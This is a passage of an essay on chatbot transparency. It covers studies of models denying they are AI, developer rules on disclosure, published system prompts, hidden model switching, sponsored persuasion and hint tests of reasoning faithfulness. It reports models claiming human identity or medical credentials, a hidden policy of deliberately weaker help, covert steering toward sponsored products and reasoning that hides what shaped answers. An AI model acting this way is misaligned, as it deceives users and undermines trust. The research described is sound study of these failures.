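The team also tried beginning the system prompts of GPT-4o and EVI with "Always disclose you are AI when asked." In speech, this made GPT-4o disclose more often with every kind of prompt, but in text it helped only with the plain assistant. EVI disclosed more often in text and barely changed in speech. When the rest of the prompt told the model to hide that it was an AI, disclosure stayed below 25% and was often zero. No deployer would have reason to write such a contradictory prompt, but the result suggests that a developer can't protect users merely by inserting a sentence ahead of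 the deployer's instructions.

Low admission rates also make a denial nearly useless as evidence. Suppose employees handle half of a bank's chats and always answer truthfully, while a chatbot handles the rest. A customer asks whether she is talking to a machine and gets the reply "I'm human". If the chatbot admits to being a machine 99% of the time and otherwise denies it, the chance that she is talking to the chatbot falls from 50% to about 1%. If it admits this half the time, the chance is still 33%. If it admits this only 1.5% of the time, the chance is almost 50%, so she has learned almost nothing from the reply, though it probably reassures her.

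The test used single questions in English with no prior conversation, so a user who has chatted with "Marcus" for an hour might get a different answer. The models are also older now. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, a month before the paper appeared, although other companies could still build on it. The figures may therefore not hold for the leading models of late 2026. Gausen and colleagues published their code, so any developer could run the same test on a current model and publish the result.

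### Surgeons who never went to medical school

Users often try to find out indirectly whether they are talking to a machine, by asking an adviser about his experience. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) tested whether models volunteer that they are AI when asked such questions. Sixteen models with publicly available weights each had 50 conversations under each of six system prompts. Four prompts assigned a human profession, one described an AI assistant and one was empty. Every conversation included the same four questions about the source and limits of the speaker's expertise, which gave 19,200 replies in total.

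With the two neutral prompts, at least 99.8% of replies acknowledged being an AI. With the professional prompts, an average of 36.2% did. The rate was 60.1% for a financial adviser, 34.3% for a small business owner, 26.5% for a classical musician and 24% for a neurosurgeon. On the opening question, about how the speaker had acquired its knowledge, only 3.8% of the neurosurgeon replies acknowledged being an AI. Some models described a medical school and a surgical residency.

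These prompts strongly encouraged such replies by giving the model a human career. The neurosurgeon, for example, had 25 years of experience at top medical centres. Diep used only one wording for each profession, so the gap between surgeon and adviser may come mostly from the biographies rather than the jobs. Larger models weren't consistently better at admitting to being machines, and models of similar size differed widely.

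In a second experiment with the neurosurgeon persona, adding "Always prioritize honesty" barely changed the disclosure rate, which went from 22.7% to 26.2%. Adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 66.6%, which still left a third of the replies without any acknowledgment. The models could evidently answer honestly while keeping the role, and a deployer such as a bank could easily add that sentence to its prompt.

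Diep's sentence seems to have worked much better than the one Gausen and colleagues tried, but the tests aren't comparable because they used different models and questions, and Diep's prompts never told the model to hide anything.

Under the proposal in *Disclosure by Design*, the imaginary residency wouldn't count as a failure, because "How did you acquire your knowledge?" isn't a direct question about identity. For a patient deciding whether to trust advice about an operation, that question is arguably more important than whether the adviser is a machine.

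### What developers let deployers change

Developers publish rules for how their models should behave, and the two best-known sets differ on this point.

Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (2026) to shape its Claude models. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the rule that Claude must never deceive people into thinking they are talking with a person, and must never deny being an AI to a user "who sincerely wants to know", even while playing another AI persona. A bank that deploys Claude could therefore rename it "Léa" and give it a different manner, but the rule does not allow the bank to have it pose as an employee. This is consistent with Anthropic's priorities, which generally rank honesty, as part of ethics, above helpfulness to the businesses that deploy Claude.

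OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Fixed rules come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level instructions, those of the company building on the model, and those of the user. OpenAI calls that company the "developer"; in the bank's case, it is the deployer. The rules that the model should not lie and should not pretend to be human are user-level defaults, so an explicit instruction from the bank or the user overrides them.

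The document gives the example of a bot called Fred, whose deployer doesn't want users to know that it runs on GPT-4. When a user asks, the approved reply is "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." This is a lie about the model, though Fred still calls itself a bot. Read literally, the rules would even let a deployer tell the model to claim to be human.

A persona alone shouldn't stop a model from admitting it is a machine, because OpenAI requires an explicit instruction before a model may lie. "You are Marcus, a 45-year-old male" gives the model a role but no instruction for what to do when somebody sincerely asks. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the document containing this requirement. It has since updated the text twice, most recently in August 2026, and mentions no change to either rule in its summaries of the updates.

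OpenAI relies partly on a separate set of rules for its customers. Its *Usage policies* (2023) stated that chatbots "must disclose to users that they are interacting with an AI system". OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, contain no such sentence. They ban deceit and impersonation, and forbid customers to state or imply that the AI holds professional credentials. This last ban would cover the imaginary surgeon. A bank that told its chatbot to pose as an employee would probably break the ban on deceit, but the model would keep giving customers the false answer until OpenAI found out.

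In ChatGPT, customisation isn't supposed to override these defaults, and OpenAI notes that users can always get "a transparent experience" there. That is little help to the bank's customer, who doesn't know she is using a model. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* defends the ranking of instructions on the grounds of human autonomy and intellectual freedom. In this case, the ranking protects the bank's freedom but reduces the customer's autonomy.

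Role-play doesn't justify letting deployers make a chatbot deny being a machine, because a deployer can't agree to a fiction on a user's behalf. Anthropic's rule applies only when a user asks "sincerely", so it already allows role-play with users who know they are talking to a machine, such as a nursing student practising on a simulated patient.

That word still leaves the model to judge whether the man who asks his Marseille detective "are you even human?" means it. Gausen and colleagues avoid the problem by treating every such question as sincere. This seems right whenever there is doubt, because interrupting his story for a sentence when he was only playing along is less harmful than deceiving him when he wanted the truth.

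Neither test included a Claude model, so the results don't show whether Anthropic's firmer rule produces more honest answers. The rule commits Anthropic to training its models to follow it, but only testing them would show how well that training worked.

### Training models to keep the rule

Gausen and colleagues describe several ways to make disclosure more reliable but did not test whether any of them do. Developers already use all of these methods for other safety purposes.

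Developers can train a chatbot to admit that it is a machine by rewarding honest answers to questions about its identity, as rated by people or another model. The model may then start every answer with "As an AI", which would annoy users and ruin stories. Developers can also put a rule requiring such honesty in a written set of principles and train the model to criticise and correct its own answers against it. Outsiders can then read the rule and argue about it, but the principles may not cover every case.

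Adversarial training most directly targets the measured failure, in which a system prompt makes the model deny being an AI. The developer collects prompts that do this and trains the model to answer truthfully despite them. The aim is to teach the model that a deployer may choose its name and tone but may not stop it from telling users who ask that it is an AI. People will keep inventing new prompts, so the developer has to keep testing.

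The developer can also add a filter, a separate program that detects identity questions and blocks a false reply before the user sees it. Filters are quick to update, but unusual phrasing easily gets past them, and the deployer may be able to switch them off.

Combining adversarial training with a filter seems sensible when a bank rents a model that runs on the developer's computers, because the bank can't remove either. Gausen and colleagues make the broader claim that deployers can't remove disclosure built into a model, but in their own test one sentence was enough to remove it. Better training might fix that for rented models, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it to lie. Four of the six models in the test have downloadable weights.

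### People who never ask

The people in most danger may never think to ask whether they are talking to a machine. Gausen and colleagues raise this objection themselves, with the example of criminals who clone a child's voice and phone the parents to demand a ransom. Parents who believe they are hearing their own child cry won't ask whether the voice is artificial.

They reply that disclosure would still make fraud harder, since criminals would have to risk being exposed by the question or work to suppress the answer. They also hope that public campaigns could teach people to ask. The first reply is weak at present because one line of text can suppress the answer. It would be stronger if the major developers fixed their models, but the most determined criminals would then move to models they can retrain. Teaching people to ask could backfire before the models become reliable, because more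 people would hear a false denial and believe it.

The objection is weaker for ordinary businesses, which do not want to commit fraud and mostly use models without modifying them. But a customer who suspects nothing has no reason to ask whether she is talking to a machine, so a business such as a bank still owes her a notice at the start of the call. Disclosure on request helps callers who missed the notice, or who heard it but began to doubt it because the voice sounded so natural.

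## Disclosing purpose, instructions, data use and commercial interests

Even if the customer knows for certain that she is talking to a machine, she still doesn't know about the bank's sales instruction. People sometimes talk for no particular reason, but developers build every computer system to achieve some goal, as CNPEN observes. She therefore has good reason to ask what the machine is for.

### Purpose and intended influence

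CNPEN's third design principle asks designers to declare a chatbot's purpose, but a company can easily do this without telling users anything. For example, a bank might instruct its chatbot, Léa, to promote a new one-year deposit. "Léa is here to help with your savings" declares a purpose, but the bank could keep that sentence unchanged if it stopped promoting the deposit. It would have to rewrite "Léa helps you choose among our own savings products, and we have asked it to mention our new one-year deposit". A fair test of whether a purpose statement is informative is whether the company would have to rewrite it if its commercial aims changed.

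CNPEN's fifth recommendation is that manufacturers who design a chatbot to influence behaviour should disclose this and obtain the user's consent, which the user can withdraw. The committee is thinking partly of nudging, which means gently pushing people towards a choice without removing the others. For example, a chatbot might mention a user's athletic friends to get him to exercise. The committee doesn't think nudging is always wrong, but wants to know whether it serves the developer, the user or the community. It also points out that developers design nudges for a statistically typical user, who may be unlike the person in the conversation. Encouragement to exercise is good for most people but bad for somebody recovering from anorexia. Developers can't tell which users are exceptions, but the users can, which is a practical reason to tell them about the nudge.

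ChatGPT's study mode, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, comes close to what the committee wanted. Students switch it on themselves, and OpenAI announced that it works through instructions written with teachers. The programmer Simon Willison got the model to print those instructions and reported on his blog that they include a rule, in capital letters, against doing the user's work. Students who find this annoying can go back to the ordinary chat.

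Withdrawing consent is harder at the bank. If the customer doesn't want Léa to steer her, the bank needs a second version of Léa without the sales instruction, or an employee who can take over. A bank that has neither will probably reduce consent to a box that everybody ticks. Consent works best when people use a chatbot because they want to be influenced, as with one that helps them stop smoking. For sales, plain disclosure is likely to do more good than asking for consent.

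The main objection to purpose statements is that many chatbots have no single purpose. Someone may ask ChatGPT for a recipe, then for help with an essay, then about her divorce. OpenAI can't declare the purpose of each conversation, but it publishes a Model Spec of about 28,000 words that describes how it wants the model to behave in general. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which a nonprofit compares the safety practices of nine developers, lists detailed specifications of model behavior only for OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta had promised one, and Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had none.

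Such a document can't replace a purpose statement from the deployer. Only the bank knows why it put Léa on its website.

### Publishing the system prompt

A company describes what it wants in a purpose statement, but the system prompt contains the instructions it actually gave the model. Seven of the nine developers published no system prompts for their deployed models, according to the Future of Life Institute. The exceptions were Anthropic, which has published the prompts for the Claude website and mobile apps since August 2024, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

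xAI began publishing because of two scandals. In February 2025 somebody made an unauthorised change to the prompt of its chatbot, Grok, which led it to censor political content. Another in May led it to make racially charged statements. The company then put Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and promised to keep them up to date.

This arrangement failed within two months. In July 2025 Grok produced antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler". Willison read the published prompt and guessed that two lines about media bias and politically incorrect claims were the cause. xAI blamed different lines, including one telling Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Willison found that these lines had never appeared in the published prompts, so anyone relying on those prompts would have missed them. xAI was updating the page by hand,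 and Willison suggested automating the updates. As of the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 review, xAI had not updated the page since December.

Anthropic's archive is better, partly because it keeps old versions. Willison (2026) compared the prompts for Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*. The newer prompt had a long section forbidding song lyrics, which appeared within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic. It also no longer had some rules against encouraging dependency, such as one against inviting people to continue the conversation. A user who wonders whether Claude is trying to keep her talking would want to know about that change, which outsiders could find only by comparing the two texts.

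Even Anthropic's archive is incomplete, since it leaves out the prompts for its coding tool, Claude Code. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a feature that lets it end abusive conversations, its answer included rules that aren't in the published prompt and attributed them to separate blocks of text that the software adds for features such as memory and web search. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but the Future of Life Institute also notes that Anthropic leaves out its tool descriptions.

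Even a complete prompt wouldn't explain everything a chatbot does. Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. According to xAI, the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and so looked up what the company or Musk might think. xAI added an instruction to stop this, which users could read on GitHub, but the cause was in the model. Ian Bicking similarly argued, about the antisemitic posts, that a small change to a prompt doesn't make other companies' models produce Nazi content.

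Deployers may not know all the instructions either. In August 2025, Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through the API that OpenAI sells to deployers. His only instruction was to speak French. The model gave the right date in French, so Willison concluded that OpenAI was adding a hidden prompt. A bank could therefore publish every word it had written for Léa and still leave out part of what the model received, which only the developer can supply.

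### Reasons for keeping prompts secret

Companies keep system prompts secret for two main reasons. The first is commercial. Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes* reports that people in the industry often think of system prompts as a chatbot's "secret sauce". The second is security, since someone who can read a rule can look for wording it doesn't cover.

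The commercial reason for secrecy is rather weak. Willison got the study-mode prompt by asking for it, and received the same text on several attempts, so a competitor could do the same. Anthropic's rivals have been able to read its prompts for more than two years without any obvious damage to its business. An instruction to promote a deposit also involves little invention. Security is a better reason, but it justifies withholding only some of the rules, such as the bank's rules on suspected fraud.

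One compromise is to show the full prompt to a regulator. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers that sign its safety chapter to include the system prompt in their model reports. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed the code, although none publishes its prompts to users. But this doesn't help in Léa's case, because the code applies to developers and the sales instruction came from the bank.

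The bank could publish a summary instead. It would have to cover every instruction that might change a customer's decision, including what Léa recommends, what it leaves out and when it passes a customer to staff. The bank could keep the exact wording private and let an auditor check the summary against it. Without an auditor, the bank alone would decide which instructions matter to customers, and it would be tempted to leave out the one about the deposit.

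### When the model changes without notice

A company can also change a chatbot's behaviour by replacing the model behind it. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with software that chose between models for each message. The software soon broke for part of a day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that this was why GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber". In the same statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, Altman promised to be more open about which model was answering. The Decoder reported that users could then find out by hovering over the "Regenerate" button.

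The next month, subscribers noticed that ChatGPT sometimes moved them to a different model. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who complained of "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers". In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI was testing a system that switched models when a conversation became sensitive or emotional. He said the switch was temporary and applied to one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Users couldn't turn the system off at the time.

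Discretion has some value here, because a banner announcing that software has judged someone to be in distress could make her feel worse. A small label with the model's name under every reply would avoid that problem and still be there for people who cared to look. Relying on users to ask has the same weakness here as it does with identity.

More troublingly, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a restriction it hid from users. If the software detected that someone was developing advanced language models, it kept answering but deliberately gave less effective help. By contrast, it openly passed dangerous questions about biology or hacking to a weaker model. Anthropic estimated that the hidden restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). According to Silicon Canals, the company reasoned that a visible restriction would help adversaries work out which wording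 to avoid.

Critics objected that a tool should either do what people ask or tell them that it won't. Anthropic soon apologised, admitting it had "made the wrong trade-off", and promised that users would see a switch to the weaker model every time (announcement reproduced in WinBuzzer, 2026). The critics were right, because secretly weakening an answer is worse than secretly switching models. A substitute model is still meant to answer well, whereas a researcher who gets deliberately poor help may spend a week on a bad suggestion and blame herself. The small percentage is also less reassuring than it looks, because while the restriction was hidden, nobody who got a poor answer could rule it out as the cause.

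Anthropic's practice is now much more open. According to its help pages, the Claude apps notify users when they switch models and label the reply with the name of the model that answered. Users can also turn off automatic switching, so that the conversation pauses and they decide what to do. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it would retire GPT-5.6 and gave the date in advance. Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that fans of the old model consider its replacement inferior. Advance notice gives them time to prepare, but they can't keep the model.

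Only the developer knows about a switch between models that happens on its own computers, so it has to tell the deployer. When one of Fable 5's safeguards blocks a request, Anthropic's system can retry it with another model and mark the result so that the deployer knows. Most of the bank's customers don't care which version of a model Léa uses, but the bank should tell them if it moves Léa to a cheaper model that gets interest rates wrong more often.

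### Should a refusal state the rule?

Suppose the customer asks Léa what the bank across the street pays on a one-year deposit. Léa could reply "I can't help with that", but the customer wouldn't know whether she had phrased the question badly, the law forbids an answer or Léa lacks the information. Or it could reply "I'm set up to discuss only this bank's products". The second reply gives her the most important fact about Léa when she needs it, and the bank risks losing only a sale.

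The argument against giving reasons is that people can use them to get around the rule. In an example in Fable 5.1's prompt, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Claude is supposed to reply that this is Sonic, decline in one sentence and offer an original character, a skateboarding axolotl. It must not explain what made Sonic recognisable, presumably because the parent could then change those details one at a time. Willison tried the request and got nearly the same reply.

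The parent learns enough from this refusal to get a different banner. But the same prompt bars Claude from reproducing lyrics that a user pastes in line by line and describes as her own song. A songwriter who did write them has a legitimate complaint, but she wouldn't know what to complain about if Claude said only "I can't do that." If she knew that Anthropic had a rule about lyrics and that Claude couldn't check who wrote them, she could use another tool or ask the company to change the rule.

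A refusal should therefore normally name the kind of rule and whose rule it is, without giving the exact trigger. When Anthropic's automatic safeguards block a request, its system already reports the category to the deployer. The bank has to explain that in words the customer can understand. Otherwise she may blame the wrong company for the rule.

### Personal data, memory and profiling

CNPEN's sixth design principle concerns the data a chatbot collects, how it adapts to its user and the profile it builds of her. These facts matter beyond privacy because information that makes a chatbot more useful to someone can also make it better at persuading her. The committee notes that developers are trying to create personalised chatbots that engage each user as efficiently as possible.

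Companies often offer one privacy setting where users need several. A company may receive someone's data, store them and train a model on them, and switching off one of these doesn't switch off the others. For example, in July 2026 researchers found that xAI's coding assistant, Grok Build, uploaded a programmer's entire project to xAI's storage, whatever she had asked it to do. In one test the model needed 192 kilobytes, but the tool sent 5.1 gigabytes. The upload could include passwords that the programmer had deleted but that remained in the project's history.

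The tool sent all this even when users had turned off the "improve the model" setting. A programmer who had read every setting would still have been misled, and only outside testing revealed the problem. Huxiu's *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026) reports that comparable tools from Anthropic and OpenAI did not upload whole projects. Musk promised to delete the data and released the program's code, and xAI disabled the uploads through a change on its own servers. But the upload code is still in the program, outsiders can't check the deletion, and a new privacy command controls only what xAI keeps, not what the tool sends.

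When a chatbot has memory, its stored notes can shape an answer without the user noticing. A screen that lists the notes, with a button to delete each one, is a more reliable way to check them than asking the chatbot what it remembers. Willison complains that chatbots are bad at answering questions about themselves, because developers train the models before they finish the products. Anthropic, in its published prompt for one model, tells the model to send people with account questions to the company's support pages.

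Such a screen can show only what the software has stored. A model can also guess from a customer's spelling and worries that she is old or short of money, and change its tone or advice without saving anything. The Reddit researchers had a model infer people's age and politics from their posts, which showed how easy such guesses are. The bank can't list guesses that exist only while the model is running, but it can tell customers in general terms that Léa adapts to what they write, or instruct Léa not to use certain characteristics.

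The usual objection is that nobody reads privacy notices, so more of them would only add clutter. Showing people their profile can also harm them. A woman who shares a tablet with her husband may not want it to display "worried about the cost of divorce". The chatbot can reduce both problems by mentioning a stored fact when it becomes relevant. Léa might ask, "You told me in May that your job was insecure. Should I take that into account?" This tells the customer that Léa stores what she has said, lets her refuse its use, and might stop her from locking up money she will need in March.

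Only the developer knows whether it stores the customer's messages itself or trains on them. The customer deals only with the bank, so the bank has to get this information from the developer and pass it on to her along with its own disclosures.

### Advertising in chatbots

Advertising makes it much more important to ask whose interests a chatbot serves. OpenAI introduced ads in ChatGPT early in 2026. By 21 October, the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users.

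The new ad formats differ in how easily people can tell the ad from the answer. In October OpenAI introduced visual ads with product pictures and "Learn more" buttons. They appear while ChatGPT is generating an image (OpenAI, *Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). Schoon's *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (2026) describes this as advertising in the processing time between prompts. Users are unlikely to mistake these ads for part of the answer because it hasn't arrived yet.

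OpenAI is also testing "Sponsored Agents", which it announced in September in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors, and the whole conversation is an advertisement. A user who has just had impartial help from ChatGPT could easily trust the sponsored agent as much, so the two conversations should look clearly different.

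Ads are hardest to recognise when they are inside a chatbot's answer, and researchers are already working on ways to put them there. *AdSteer* (2026) uses an AI judge to estimate whether users would notice the product links in a chatbot's reply and want to click on them. The judge is not asked whether users would know that somebody paid for the links, which they could notice without realising this.

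Models readily comply with such schemes. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test of 23 models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when the operator gently encouraged them to. The paper repeated the test on twelve models and tried defences that an ordinary user could type. A request of about thirty tokens (words or pieces of words) was very effective. The strongest defence cut sponsored recommendations by an average factor of 47 in ten open-source models and to zero in two OpenAI models.

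### Do people notice sponsored recommendations?

The best evidence on users comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers asked 2,012 American eBook readers to choose a book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The software randomly designated one in five of the displayed books as sponsored. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which ones.

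| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

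Participants who chose at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself, but instructing the chatbot to persuade made a very large difference. Fewer than a quarter of participants in the persuasion group reported any bias. The five models did not differ significantly.

The most important result for disclosure is that the labels lowered the share of sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Labels may still help, since the published margins of error allow for anything from no effect to a reduction of about 12 points. The comparison is also less certain because the labelled group took part two weeks after the unlabelled one, in a separate study. But even with a 12-point reduction, about half of the participants would still have chosen a sponsored book.

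The accuracy figures also need care, because anyone who reported no bias scored zero, and a participant who saw the labels may have thought an openly labelled ad wasn't bias. So the 35.1% doesn't mean the other participants overlooked the labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels without applying them to the chatbot's arguments.

The conversations show why that would be easy to do. The models rarely made outright false claims. They described sponsored books at greater length and with more enthusiasm, and described the others flatly or added warnings. Disparaging the alternatives predicted sponsored choices better than praising the sponsored book did, although this is only a correlation. A label on the sponsored book does not reveal that the chatbot has undersold the other four. This may also be why asking for a table helps, since the model then has to describe every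 option under the same headings.

When offered a dollar instead of the book, participants in all five groups kept the book at similar rates, so they were not obviously unhappy with their choices. After the researchers explained the experiment, the share who kept it fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion groups, including the one that had seen the labels. That group had apparently learned something from the explanation that was not on the labels.

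It isn't clear how far these results apply to Léa. The books cost $7.40 on average, participants weren't spending their own money, and the researchers had asked them not to look the books up elsewhere. A saver can compare interest rates in a minute, but she can't look up whether she will enjoy a novel. On the other hand, she may trust her bank more than an unfamiliar shopping tool, and she talks to Léa more than once. Salvi and colleagues list financial products among the cases that still need testing.

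They propose stronger measures than labels: separating recommendations from commercial aims, having independent auditors inspect system prompts, or limiting the persuasive techniques that a shopping chatbot may use. The bank could easily adopt the first. One program would choose suitable products with no data on which ones the bank wants to sell, and the new deposit would appear in a marked box beside the recommendation. The customer could then ignore the box, whereas she can't ignore a sales instruction that has shaped all of the advice.

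The party that earns the money is best placed to disclose it. For Léa, that is the bank, and for ads in ChatGPT, it is OpenAI, which sells the ad space and controls how the ads look. With a Sponsored Agent, the business and OpenAI must share the duty, because the business knows what it told the agent to sell, but only OpenAI can make sure that users notice when they have moved from ChatGPT's own answers to a conversation with an advertiser.

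## How a chatbot can explain its answers

A customer who knows about every advertiser and every hidden instruction may still want to know whether an answer is right and why the chatbot gave it. Under CNPEN's seventh design principle, developers should find ways to help users understand how a chatbot behaves, but the principle doesn't specify any. Companies mostly choose from four: the model's stated reasons, its sources, an expression of confidence, and a general warning that it makes mistakes.

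Imagine that a man who takes ramipril, a common drug for high blood pressure, asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The chatbot advises paracetamol instead.

| What the chatbot adds | On this question | What he can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons | "Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, and with ramipril it can harm the kidneys." | Judge whether the reasons make sense and apply to him |
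| Sources | A link to the patient leaflet for ramipril | Open it and look for ibuprofen |
| Confidence | "I'm sure about regular use, but less sure that one tablet would matter." | Decide whether to ask a pharmacist |
| General warning | "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." | Bear in mind that any answer could be wrong |

This advice is standard. But if the chatbot had told him that ibuprofen was fine, it could have given a fluent reason for that too, and the general warning would have been identical. A reason or warning helps a user catch mistakes only if it looks different, or leads the user to find something different, when the answer is wrong.

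### Plausible reasons and faithful ones

Robbins's distinction between justifying a decision and explaining it applies here too. If the man asks the chatbot why it advised against ibuprofen, it will normally tell him why ibuprofen is a bad idea, not what led it to give that advice. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that a chatbot's explanation gives details that support its answer, but these don't necessarily describe how the model arrived at it.

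When a chatbot advises a user on ramipril to take paracetamol instead of ibuprofen, supporting details may be all he needs. If ibuprofen does strain the kidneys of people on ramipril, he can act on that fact however the model arrived at its answer. But he needs a faithful explanation, one that names what actually produced the answer, if the cause might be something he would object to. For example, a paracetamol maker might have paid for the recommendation, or the chatbot might have gone along with a hunch he mentioned.

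Without any intention to deceive, a model can easily give a good reason that played no part in its answer, because it writes explanations as it writes everything else, by producing likely text. If the man asks for reasons afterwards, the model can draw on the conversation but has no record of the calculations behind its answer. Its training text presumably contained many explanations of why people with high blood pressure should avoid ibuprofen, so it is likely to give a similar one whatever led to its answer.

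Reasoning models should be better at explaining their answers, because they write out intermediate steps first and those steps can affect the result. But the steps can still leave out something that mattered. Boppana and colleagues also examined models' internal activity in 2026 and found that models often reach an answer early, then go on producing reasoning that doesn't change it.

### The hint test

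Nobody can simply read off what caused a model's answer, so researchers plant a cause and check whether the model reports it. The test works like this:

1. Put a multiple-choice question to the model and note its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to another option, such as a remark that a professor favours it.
3. If the model switches to that option, conclude that the hint probably caused the switch.
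4. Check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts how the method developed. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues put biasing features into prompts, such as answers suggested by a supposed expert. The models followed these cues but didn't mention them in their explanations. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so length and apparent care don't show that an explanation is faithful.

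Young then gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. The hints included the professor's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model itself, and a supposedly leaked answer key. The test used 498 exam questions and 41,832 runs, and the hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of those cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest share, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. A model's family and training method predicted this share better than its size did.

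These percentages depend partly on what counts as acknowledging a hint. When Young classified the same cases by three methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. That is enough to change the ranking of models with similar scores, but it can't account for the 50-point gap between the best and the worst.

Users may fare much worse than the low scores suggest, because many see only the final answer and not the reasoning before it. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words connected with the hint, in 10,506 cases where a model had chosen the wrong option that the hint pointed to.

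| Where words connected with the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| In neither | 11.8% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which ranked highest in the first paper, mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer in 92.5% of cases. At the other end of the range, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B did so in 19.6%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in none of 819 visible answers. An auditor who reads a model's reasoning and a user who reads its answer could therefore come to opposite conclusions about how open the model is.

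Where models mentioned a hint also depended on the kind of hint. When they followed the professor, they mentioned this in both the reasoning and the answer 58.8% of the time. When they used the leaked answer key, they most often mentioned it only in the reasoning (62.7%). Young hypothesizes that this comes from training that rewards only the final answer, where mentioning a leaked key might look suspicious.

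Another explanation is that answers are much shorter than reasoning, so they have less room for any particular word. Searching for words also misses paraphrases and counts words such as "source" and "pattern" that can appear for other reasons. Some models would also have chosen the wrong option without a hint. The 55.4% is therefore a rough figure, but crude counting can't easily explain 5,820 cases in one direction against 48 in the other.

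Neither paper covers the leading models of late 2026, and few people include leaked answer keys in their questions. But people do reveal who they are by how they write. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) gave 41 models three versions of 19 mental health cases, written as a clinician, a relative and the patient might write them. One case was binge-eating disorder, for which the US drug regulator has approved only one medicine, lisdexamfetamine. When asked simply what they would recommend, the models named it in 92% of replies to the clinician, 36% to the relative and 18% to the patient.

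There may be good reasons for this. Patients can't prescribe for themselves, and the clinician's version named the diagnosis, while the patient's was a hurried message with spelling mistakes. But a patient who gets a sensible reply about therapy, with sensible reasons, can't tell from those reasons that a differently worded question would probably have brought up a drug. Finding that out requires asking the question several ways and comparing the replies, as Flathers and colleagues did. Few patients would think to do this, but a developer could do it routinely and publish the results.

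### What an explanation does to its reader

An explanation might help people judge an answer even if it doesn't describe how the model works. Kim and colleagues tested this with 308 American adults and a fictional chatbot called Theta. The study used factual questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil (it doesn't). Theta's answers were sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and each came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links to sources, or with both.

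| What came with Theta's answer | Participants correct when Theta was right | Participants correct when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether or not it was right. They also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When Theta was right and gave no sources, 71% of people said they would probably ask a follow-up question without an explanation, compared with 28% with an explanation. Sources made people agree more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones.

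Explanations can still be worth giving, because when a chatbot is nearly always right, anything that persuades people to believe it makes them right more often. If a chatbot were right 95% of the time and people responded to it as they did to Theta, they would end up with the correct answer 65% of the time when it gave only answers, 71% with sources, 75% with explanations and 77% with both. On these figures, sources alone would beat the combination only if the chatbot were right less than about 57% of the time.

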